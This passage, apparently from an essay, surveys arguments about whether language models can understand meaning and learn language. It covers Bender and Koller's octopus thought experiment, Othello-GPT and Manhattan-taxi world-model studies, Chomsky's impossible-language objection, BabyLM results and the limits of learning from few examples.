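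The conjecture about writing the program is more robust, although van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved it. A child's brain suggests that a feasible way of learning exists, but people might never discover it, and finding it could take anything from one good idea to a rerun of evolution. Deutsch's view that the missing piece is a new theory is consistent with this, as is the narrower claim that nobody will reach AGI by making present language models bigger. Neither the theorem nor its rebuttal bears on that narrower claim, which depends on what happens when developers try.

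The optimists don't have a proof either. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that "possible in principle" doesn't imply "inevitable", and Guerzhoy agrees. But engineers rarely wait for a proof that something can be built, and Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level system, they will do so before anyone proves that one is possible.

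## Whether a system trained on text can understand

Even if a machine could learn to behave like a person with an affordable amount of computing, it might be learning from the wrong material. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that text alone can't teach a system what words mean, however much of it there is. (NLU stands for natural language understanding, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University.) Their argument is short:

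1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text has access to form and nothing else.
3. Therefore, such a system can't learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker might intend to communicate by using it. To understand an expression is to work back from e to i, which takes more than knowing the standard meanings of words. For example, a listener who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to guess that a China trip is a person who has recently been to China. The intent doesn't have to concern physical objects, because people also talk about bank accounts and imaginary worlds.

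Bender and Koller, unlike Searle, think that a lack of understanding limits what a machine can do. They hold that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. Each finds a telegraph, and they exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

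At first this works, because A and B mostly chatted about their days and O can produce more of the same. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O has never seen a coconut or a rope and couldn't pick either out of a row of objects. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A talked about ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

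Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller predict that O will have nothing useful to say, since the problem requires matching words to real things, reasoning and creative thinking. They write that O would fail the Turing test at this point if the bear hadn't eaten A before she noticed the deception.

In December 2019 Bender and Koller tried A's plea for help against a bear on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of that year. One reply was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another was to place the sticks over her head, after which her heart would stop and she would feel no fear. A third began "#YouCanDoIt". They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its five attempts gave a number: seven, six, ten and five. Bender and Koller argued that no pure language model could do this sum.

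The story conflates O's inability to pick out a coconut with its inability to tell A how to use her sticks. A bear expert on the telephone couldn't see the sticks either, but could still help, because advice consists of words. Today's chatbots, whose training text includes survival guides, can repeat the standard advice about bears. Bender and Koller reply that more text makes no difference, since people constantly have new things to say, and O would have to memorize infinitely many replies. That would be true if O could only memorize, like the giant tables of Block and Maudlin. But if O can work out new replies from regularities in the old messages, whether it can help A depends on how much the messages reveal about the islands.

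In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this position its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means involving chance. They describe a language model as stringing together pieces of language from its training text according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. The comparison also implies that a model intends nothing by what it writes, just as a parrot that squawks "Fire!" isn't warning anybody. Sam Altman responded in a 2022 tweet, which Bender quotes: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Piantadosi and Hill gave a more useful answer in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), arguing that language models, unlike parrots, have rich and structured internal states that cause what they write, so nobody can tell whether a model means anything without examining those states.

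### Words that point at nothing

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Felix Hill, then at DeepMind, also question whether meaning depends on a link to things in the world. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", though presumably none exists, and "perpetual motion machine", though none can exist. Even "postage stamp" isn't tied to a particular kind of object. A country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and people would still recognize them as stamps because they are bought and attached to mail to get it delivered.

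According to conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mostly in how its concept relates to other concepts. For example, when credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains plenty of evidence about such relations, because people with those concepts wrote it.

Bender and Koller had already answered a version of this argument. They accept that a system could learn a kind of "deep syntax" from form alone, but they say that calling it meaning ignores that language is for conveying intentions. They could add that their definition covers abstract and hypothetical worlds, so it allows for "justice" and imaginary accordions.

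The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Piantadosi and Hill concede that O lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. They compare O to people who didn't yet know that water is H₂O but still meant something by "water". Bender and Koller concede that language models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning. Whether machines will match people depends on how many tasks a system can do with the part of meaning that text supplies.

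Other philosophers and linguists doubt that a speaker needs personal contact with a thing to talk about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community in which his name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to him in much the same way. According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the idea that meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker, such as this history, has dominated the philosophy of language since the 1980s. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

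### What an octopus could work out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, argues that astronomers were once in the octopus's position. They watched lights move across the sky but couldn't touch them and didn't know why they moved. Copernicus's first models predicted the motions less well than the best Earth-centred ones, which matched the observations by adding circles upon circles. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler theory, helped astronomers choose correctly. Guerzhoy suggests that O could likewise look for the simplest world that would explain all the messages. It might begin with the tides, which it can feel, by noticing which words A and B use when the water is high. Even without such shared experience, it might recognize a number such as π.

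The comparison is too favorable to the octopus. Astronomers saw the planets themselves and had spent their lives throwing and dropping objects on Earth, while O gets only messages about things. Learning to predict also doesn't always lead to the simplest theory. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted their paths very accurately, but when the researchers used it to predict forces, the results followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says the reason for this failure remained unclear and sets out to find it.

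Guerzhoy's evidence from arithmetic is better. He cites a 2023 study in which researchers taught small language models to add whole numbers. Bender and Koller had chosen arithmetic as their example of an external world that a pure language model couldn't handle, so their prediction failed. In 2019 they took GPT-2's wrong digits as evidence that it lacked meaning, so right digits should be some evidence of meaning, even if they respond that the models produce them without grasping numbers.

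### The board inside the network

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the game to test whether a network that sees only a list of moves can learn about the board. They gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token (the four in the centre start out occupied). They then trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board.

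After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this. When the researchers removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the total, and trained the network again, its error rate on games it hadn't seen was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for the board in the network's internal activity. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. A probe can sometimes work out the answer by itself, so they also trained one on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. That probe was wrong on 26.2% of squares.

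A probe might be able to read the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity even if the model doesn't use that information to choose moves. So Li and colleagues altered the activity in the middle of a game until the probe's reading showed that a single disc had changed colour, then checked whether the model's next moves were legal on the altered board. They counted both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered board. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

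Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network uses a simpler code, marking squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) also showed that adding or subtracting fixed patterns of activity is enough to edit the network's representation of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven larger or differently built models on the game. With enough data, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to between 3% and 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller.

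Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the idea that a predictor can only store which symbols tend to follow which. It is less clear whether it refutes Bender and Koller. They wrote in 2020 that a network's internal representations are not meanings, because they lack an interpretation, and that such representations wouldn't be enough to build a coconut catapult. It was the researchers, not Othello-GPT, who connected its activity to a board. If people played the same game with cups on a tray, the lists of moves would be identical and so would the network. But a player needs the structure of the game to make legal moves, whether the pieces are cups or discs.

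### A taxi that loses its place

The test matters more in a world messier than Othello. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, which in their data had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks' next turn was legal almost every time, but when the researchers drew the map that the routes implied, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks did even worse on detours. One network, trained on shortest routes, completed 99% of trips with legal turns, but only 6% when the researchers replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn that it rated least likely. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

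Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside these networks and found a faithful map in one that had trained on random routes instead of shortest ones. When they edited the taxi's position in the network's activity, the network made the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases. Its problem was losing track of the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and on long trips, far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection fades, so the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

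The networks that learned from shortest routes had no such map:

| Measured by Beckmann and colleagues | Trained on wandering routes | Trained on shortest routes |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections that a probe can reliably identify | 99.6% | 12.7% |
| Streets that a probe can recover | 89.2% | 23.5% |
| Long trips without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 71.7% |
| Trips completed despite constant detours | 63.1% | 0% |

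The gap seems to come from the training data, since shortest routes contain little information about the streets beside them. Size doesn't explain it, because a network about as small as the one trained on shortest routes scored 99.7% on the first measure after training on wandering routes.

These networks are tiny and learned only moves or turns, but *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found representations of geographic space and calendar time in Llama-2, a Meta language model trained on ordinary text. So Carroll's 2023 claim that language models don't model the world at all was too strong. But none of these experiments shows that a model has a good map of any particular subject, and the taxi results show that it can have one and still get lost.

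### Training on more than text

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems "trained only on the task of string prediction", and they said what kind of training would supply what those systems lack. Few of the models people now use are trained only that way.

Bender and Koller give the example of a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing website GitHub. The model never sees what any program does, but then has to run one. They define the meaning of a Java program as the relation between its inputs and its outputs, so the model has had no chance to learn it. In another example, a model trained on a pile of text and a pile of unlinked photographs has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and unfair, and say that this is the point, because the gap in the training data makes them impossible.

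Developers have since filled much of that gap. They train models on pictures paired with descriptions, and the later stages of training also help. Program tests and the results agents get from running code are evidence of what programs do, and people's ratings carry some information about whether an answer served the asker's intention. Bender and Koller accepted in 2020 that a system could learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data reflects what people intend, and called this an exciting avenue of research.

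In 2026, however, Bender writes that the models behind today's chatbots are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". She discusses human ratings mainly as badly paid work that companies hide to make their systems look intelligent. She may be right about the working conditions, but a model can still learn something from badly paid ratings.

A defender of the 2020 argument could say that captions and ratings are a poor substitute for interacting with people. Bender and Koller cite a study in which babies learning English picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from television, and they stress that children learn words while attending to the same thing as someone else. This is good evidence about children, but it doesn't show that every kind of learner needs shared attention.

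### One success, two readings

A lack of understanding would limit what machines can do only if some tasks require understanding in the disputed sense. Translation shows how hard it is to establish that a task does. Around 2018, researchers built systems that learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no example translations. Bender and Koller admitted that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on human translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that such a success could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

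Bender's 2026 article considers how to translate a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one, the police denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence; in the other, because they advocated it. In French, "they" becomes *elle* if it means the police and usually *ils* if it means the protesters, so a translator has to know who is more likely to fear violence and who to advocate it. Bender says that patterns in text can approximate the right choice, but that choosing correctly generally requires understanding the text and society.

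Suppose a machine translates every such sentence correctly. Some people will conclude that it understands, and others that the task never required understanding, but both will agree that it can translate. If critics of language models take the second view after every success, nothing a machine does can refute them, but they also can't use their argument to predict which tasks machines will fail at.

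Skeptics have a better case when a machine succeeds at one task and fails at a closely related one. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats, and it solved every one. They also gave it different lists of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements, and asked which further statements were possible. It often gave different answers for equivalent lists, and scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Someone who understood the puzzles in the ordinary sense would do better. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so we can't infer from the score how current models would do, but the method is good because it uses the claim that a model doesn't understand to predict how it will perform.

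### Why Bender gives no date

Bender declines to forecast because she denies that "AI" names one coherent technology. The label covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, recommend films, match faces and produce text. The shared name suggests a single flexible intelligence, but these are separate systems built for separate purposes. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and Bender, who also wrote the book *The AI Con* together, say that AGI "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". If Bender made a forecast, she would be conceding that the term names something that could arrive.

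Hanna and Bender are mainly concerned with the political effects of the term "AGI". They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said that AGI would solve climate change, so the emissions of AI systems were no cause for worry. They advise anyone who hears a promise or a warning about AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to cover up. This is a sensible question to ask someone selling a product, and it would be even if AGI existed.

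Bender also argues that language models impress so many people because readers make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it, and can't easily stop when there isn't one. An early example is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. The program imitated a psychotherapist by turning statements into questions. If a user typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender suggests that claims about "reasoning" in language models rest on the same mistake of imagining a mind behind the text.

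People's tendency to imagine a mind behind the text they read is a strong reason to distrust impressions from conversation, including the feeling that a chatbot understands. It can't explain the Navier–Stokes proof, because a computer checked that. Bender's point about separate systems has also become weaker, now that a single language model can translate, write programs and describe photographs. The term "AGI" is certainly vague, but anyone who finds it useless can ask instead whether a machine will do a year of accounts as well as a good accountant. That question has an answer whatever one thinks of the people asking it.

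### Language and thought in the brain

Neuroscience offers a different reason to doubt that language models can think. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, reviews evidence that the brain handles language and thinking largely in separate networks. Areas on the left side of the brain respond when people listen, read or speak, but hardly at all when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke, can still add, play chess and reason about causes. Other people can speak fluently but have serious difficulty reasoning.

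Some critics conclude that language models are on the wrong track. In *Large language mistake*, a 2025 article for The Verge, Benjamin Riley argued that if thinking is separate from language, a better model of language will only ever be better at language. Piantadosi, who helped write the review, had argued two years earlier that language models capture important parts of meaning, so he evidently doesn't think the separation of thought from language rules this out.

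The conclusion doesn't follow, because the review is about how brains divide their work, and a network that learns from text doesn't have to divide it the same way. Aphasia shows that people can play chess without language, but this doesn't rule out learning chess from written records of games, and written records contain the results of a great deal of thinking. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet it learned to track the board, which isn't a linguistic skill.

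The conclusion is weaker still for models given further training that rewards correct answers and not just fluent sentences. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko, used the brain evidence more carefully in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They found that the models of the time had largely mastered the rules and patterns of language but were unreliable at using it to reason. Doing better, they found, often took specialized training or outside tools, and developers have since added a great deal of both.

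## Whether machines must learn language as children do

Hardly anyone still disputes that language models write grammatical English. Chomsky and colleagues object to how the models learned it. They argued in 2023 that a young child unconsciously works out a grammar from "minuscule data", because people are born with a universal grammar, a set of built-in limits on what a human language can be like. ChatGPT has no such limits. It needs enormous amounts of text, and it would learn English no more easily than a language that no child could acquire. They concluded that such programs explain nothing about language and lack the most important part of intelligence, the ability to say what could not be the case.

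The essay conflates a scientific claim with a claim about what machines can do. The scientific claim is that a language model is not a theory of how people acquire language, since such a theory would have to explain why children end up with the grammars they do. The other claim is that these programs have "ineradicable defects", so their predictions will always be superficial. Facts about children are directly relevant to the scientific claim, but they matter to the second only if some task requires a mind that learned the way children do.

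Chomsky and colleagues give one grammatical example that can be tested. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John does the talking, but in "John is too stubborn to talk to", he is the person nobody can talk to. They thought ChatGPT might well get the shorter sentence wrong by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where John does the eating in both. Today's chatbots explain the shorter sentence correctly. Their training data may have included the explanation, since linguists have discussed the sentence for decades, but the chatbots also handle new sentences of the same kind.

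### Counting the words

A common estimate, from a 1995 study by the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, is that children hear about 30,000 words a day. That makes 11 million a year and 100 million by the age of nine. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, used this rate to convert the training data of language models into years of childhood. Meta trained Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, on about 9 trillion tokens. If a token counts as a word, that comes to

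9,000,000,000,000 ÷ (30,000 × 365) ≈ 820,000 years

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Makes It Possible* that Qwen2.5, a Chinese model released in 2024, was trained on 18 trillion tokens. A child would need over 1.6 million years to hear that much language.

Other estimates of what children hear are lower. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, equate 10 million words with the first two to five years of life. At that rate, a person would reach 100 million words at the age of twenty or later. So 100 million words by early adolescence is a reasonable middle figure, and Llama 3.2 trained on 90,000 times as many. No plausible correction to that figure closes the gap. Someone who listened to ordinary talk for 16 hours a day would hear about a billion words in twenty years, and Llama 3.2 trained on 9,000 times as many.

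The ratio exaggerates the difference in one respect, because children get more than words. A child who hears "cup", for example, is often looking at one. Technology Networks' *Toddlers still learn language faster than AI* describes a theory by Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues that children learn so well because they combine speech with what they see and do and with cues from other people.

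Most of those trillions of tokens teach something other than grammar. Llama 3.2 learned chemistry, law and programming from them, which a nine-year-old doesn't learn from conversation. Yian Zhang and colleagues found in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021) that models learn most of the grammar researchers test from 10 to 100 million words, but need billions to learn everyday knowledge. A fairer comparison would train a model on as many words as a child encounters and test only its grammar.

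### A child's ration

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced that the 2026 round would include Dutch and Chinese as well as English.

The usual test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best results so far. The top model, GPT-BERT from the 2024 round, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. The winners of the 2025 round didn't beat it on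 this test. Individual people score around 90%, and a majority vote among them scores 96%.

That looks close, but the models had advantages that children don't. A child hears each sentence once, but until 2025 the rules let a model go through the text any number of times, and they now allow ten passes. A model limited to 100 million words can therefore train on a billion, counting repeats. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules also set no limit on computing power.

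The models do much worse on the constructions that matter most to linguists in Chomsky's tradition, the ones children rarely hear. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?", though nobody teaches them the difference. Linguists who searched 11,308 utterances addressed to children found no examples of the bad pattern, as expected, but only two of the good pattern in "Who did you say that Sue loves?" A child who judged by frequency alone would have almost no reason to treat the two differently. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus: if children can't learn a rule from what they hear, yet every speaker ends up with it, something in the child must supply it.

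Ziv, Lan and colleagues tested eight models on this rule and on two other rare constructions. Seven of them, including GPT-2, whose training text was equivalent to 730 years of listening, overwhelmingly gave the higher probability to the wrong continuation. The exception was Llama 3.2, which was trained on the equivalent of 820,000 years. The researchers add that recent versions of ChatGPT also seem to handle the rule, perhaps partly because their training text included papers about it. These results are good evidence that the models don't learn as children do, and equally good evidence that a machine can learn the rule if it has enough text.

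Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. This is another sign of the difference, because if a model learned as a child does, one would expect the kind of language children hear to have some effect. They conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute nor prove the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

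*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) brought the comparison to the general press in August 2026. It draws on interviews in *MIT Technology Review* and reports no new experiment on infants. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator". His account is compatible with the BabyLM scores, because choosing the better of two sentences is much easier than writing one.

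### A rule that no language has

Chomsky and colleagues' other charge is that language models learn "humanly impossible languages" just as readily as real ones. An impossible language is an invented one that breaks a rule all human languages seem to obey. Real grammars work with phrases, for example, and never require a speaker to count words. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, invented a version of English that does require it. They removed the ending from each present-tense verb and put a marker four words later, S for singular and P for plural:

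- English: The girl sings in the very old church.
- Counting version: The girl sing in the very old S church.

The marker belongs to "sing", but it appears inside a phrase about a church. The rule takes one line to state, and a simple program could apply it without error, yet linguists think no child would acquire it as part of a mother tongue.

Their evidence is indirect. No known language has such a rule, and Kallini and Potts (2025) observe in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that raising children on an impossible language to see what happened would be deeply unethical. Adults can learn these rules as puzzles, so "impossible" means something like "impossible to pick up as a first language". In a 2003 experiment, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of foreign languages and some invented ones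 that involved counting words. The volunteers learned both, but activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain long associated with grammar, increased only as they learned the real rules.

Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a child-sized collection of English text and on altered copies of it, with five training runs per version. They measured how well each model predicted new sentences in its own language, using perplexity:

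perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

The quantity in brackets is the prediction penalty that training minimises. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

Text in random order was the hardest to learn, followed by versions that shuffled every sentence of a given length in the same fixed way, and then by versions that shuffled tokens only within small groups. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The counting version came very close, so Kallini and colleagues also examined the markers alone and found that the models assigned them higher probability when they came right after the verb. They suggest that a network trained to predict the next token does best when related words are near each other, as they usually are in human languages.

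### Ten percent harder

These results contradict the essay as written, since "equal facility" would mean no difference. Bowers and Mitchell, whose 2020 experiment was the only one Chomsky and colleagues had cited, argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that this contradiction means little. They say random text is hard because there's nothing in it to learn, and a shuffle that differs for every sentence length is hard because it amounts to many languages at once. They give more weight to the finding that the models learned some of the other impossible languages, including partly reversed English, almost as easily as real English.

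A model that finds a backwards language slightly harder to learn does not show the same limitation as a person who can't learn one. The linguist Tim Hunter also raised a problem with the counting test in the journal *Computational Linguistics*. The test contains no rule based on phrases. Its "natural" version puts the marker zero words after the verb and its "impossible" version puts it four words after, so the comparison may show only that short distances are easier than long ones.

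Other researchers have since tried more languages, with conflicting results. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 12 languages, and in 11 of them the real language was easier to learn than every scrambled version. The exception was Italian, which was not significantly easier than a version with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped. But Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for the model than English shuffled in groups of three, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ease of learning explained which languages exist.

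Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no consistent preference for real languages over altered ones. The real language was easier for the model in 28 of 54 comparisons across nine languages, about as many as chance would predict. In seven of the nine, the model did no better on the real language than on a version that swaps the first and third words of every sentence. They divided text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and changed some training settings. They admit that this might explain the disagreement, but argue that a real preference shouldn't be so fragile. I would be surprised if a human child's limits depended on such details.

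Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* reports a large gap, with an average penalty of 1.81 on reversed text against 0.83 on natural text, but it used only one training run per language. Jia and colleagues gave the altered versions of English to much bigger models and found that most of the gaps shrank. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on each altered version than on the matching version of ordinary English.

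| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in random order | +84% | +92% | +39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | +58% | +37% | +17% |
| Every second token moved to the end | +30% | +15% | +10% |
| Reversed from a random point onwards | +10% | +7% | +3% |
| Verb marker four words late | +33% | +13% | +1% |

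Jia and colleagues think that bigger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, and that this brings them closer to Chomsky's description. But the two larger models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. They were like an English speaker learning Pig Latin, which is much easier than learning it from birth with no English. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen2.5, with half a billion weights, had a gap of only 2% on the counting rule, far smaller than the larger Llama's.

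Together, the experiments suggest that language models have mild preferences, some of which resemble ours, but nothing like the firm limits that Chomsky attributes to children.

### Linguists who draw the opposite lesson

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Steven Piantadosi argues that the models are serious theories of language because they learn grammar from data without having one built in. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald take a milder view in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025). They cite the impossible-language experiments as evidence that the models' inductive biases partly match those behind human languages. Bazin and colleagues reply that Chomsky's approach has not been refuted, because no model has yet mastered the disputed constructions from a child-sized amount of text.

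Kallini and Potts propose changing the models until they better separate possible from impossible languages, then asking which change caused the improvement. For instance, present models have nearly perfect memory for long stretches of text, and a model with a worse memory might depend more on nearby words, as people seem to. This approach does not require either side to be right, and it would make the models useful to linguists even if they learn quite differently from children.

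Gašper Beguš, a linguist at Berkeley, and two colleagues came closer to testing ability in *Large Linguistic Models*. They asked models to draw the tree structure of a sentence, find its ambiguities, and work out the sound rules of small invented languages, as a linguist would. OpenAI's o1 did far better than the other models they tried. Since the languages were new, it couldn't have copied their sound rules from a textbook. Chomsky and colleagues had written that such programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax", but a program that correctly diagrams an unfamiliar sentence has gone some way toward explaining them.

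### If Chomsky is right about children

Even if Chomsky is right that children have a universal grammar, that language models lack one, and that we can learn nothing from the models about how people acquire language, a machine might still use language as well as an adult, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Bowers and Mitchell claim only that the experiments count against language models "as models of human language", not that the models are less useful as translators or lawyers.

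A machine that can master both English and the counting version can do everything an English speaker can do and more, so learning impossible languages isn't a handicap in itself. It would be a handicap if the machine slipped into the counting version when it was supposed to be writing English, but that doesn't happen.

Chomsky and colleagues argue that how a system learns affects what it can do. Someone who drops an apple can describe its fall or predict the next one, but explaining the fall also requires saying what would have happened without gravity. They think people find explanations because the mind restricts which ones it will consider, whereas a system that can learn anything, including that the earth is flat, has no way to rule anything out. The Navier–Stokes proof is hard to reconcile with this, because a proof rules things out. But the argument is partly right, because a learner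 that starts with fewer restrictions has more possibilities to eliminate and so needs more evidence, which isn't always available.

### When there is little to learn from

The 820,000 years hardly matter for most work, because a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as the hardware allows, while every child has to start again. Long study also doesn't make a good translator any less useful.

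But a machine that needed thousands of examples to learn a task would fail at jobs where those examples don't exist, however well it wrote. A doctor may meet a disease with a dozen recorded cases, and an engineer may have to find out why a one-off machine has stopped. Even a bookkeeper spends the first months learning things about the firm that nobody has written down, such as which supplier always sends the wrong invoice.

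Language models can learn from text a user gives them, without any change to their weights, which partly answers the objection that they learn slowly. Google tested this in 2024 by giving Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, though it did worse in the other direction. So a model that learned its first languages very slowly can learn another quickly, and its earlier training seems to make this possible.

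This kind of learning lasts only while the text remains in the model's context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers don't update the weights after every conversation because new training tends to overwrite what the network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and separately, while the neocortex changes slowly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers the lack of such continual learning a major obstacle to general intelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said the problem may be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026.

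Some skills also come only from trying things. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper in which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that toddlers switch easily between watching others and experimenting for themselves. AI developers mostly treat these as separate kinds of training, and machines need a huge number of attempts to learn by trial and error. That is practical in chess or programming, where a computer can run millions of attempts and check each one. But a trainee nurse learning to calm a frightened patient gets only a few attempts a week, and few of those can go badly.

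An agent can get around some of this by keeping notes. The machine bookkeeper could write down that the supplier's invoices are wrong and read the note next month. Whether notes can replace experience probably depends on the job. They should work well for facts about suppliers, but less well for skills that experts can't put into words.

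## What AI systems can and cannot do at the end of 2026

If machines need huge numbers of examples to learn, they should do well at problems that resemble their training data and badly at unfamiliar ones. Marcus has been saying so since 1998. R&D World quotes him telling an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that these systems "can often have problems" with things unlike those in their training. His examples included models that produce five hands when asked for three and models that can't label the parts of an elephant.

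In 2024 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and Martha Lewis gave OpenAI's models puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?", then similar puzzles using a shuffled alphabet. People still did well on the shuffled version, but the models' scores fell sharply. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. The conversation also covers a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture.

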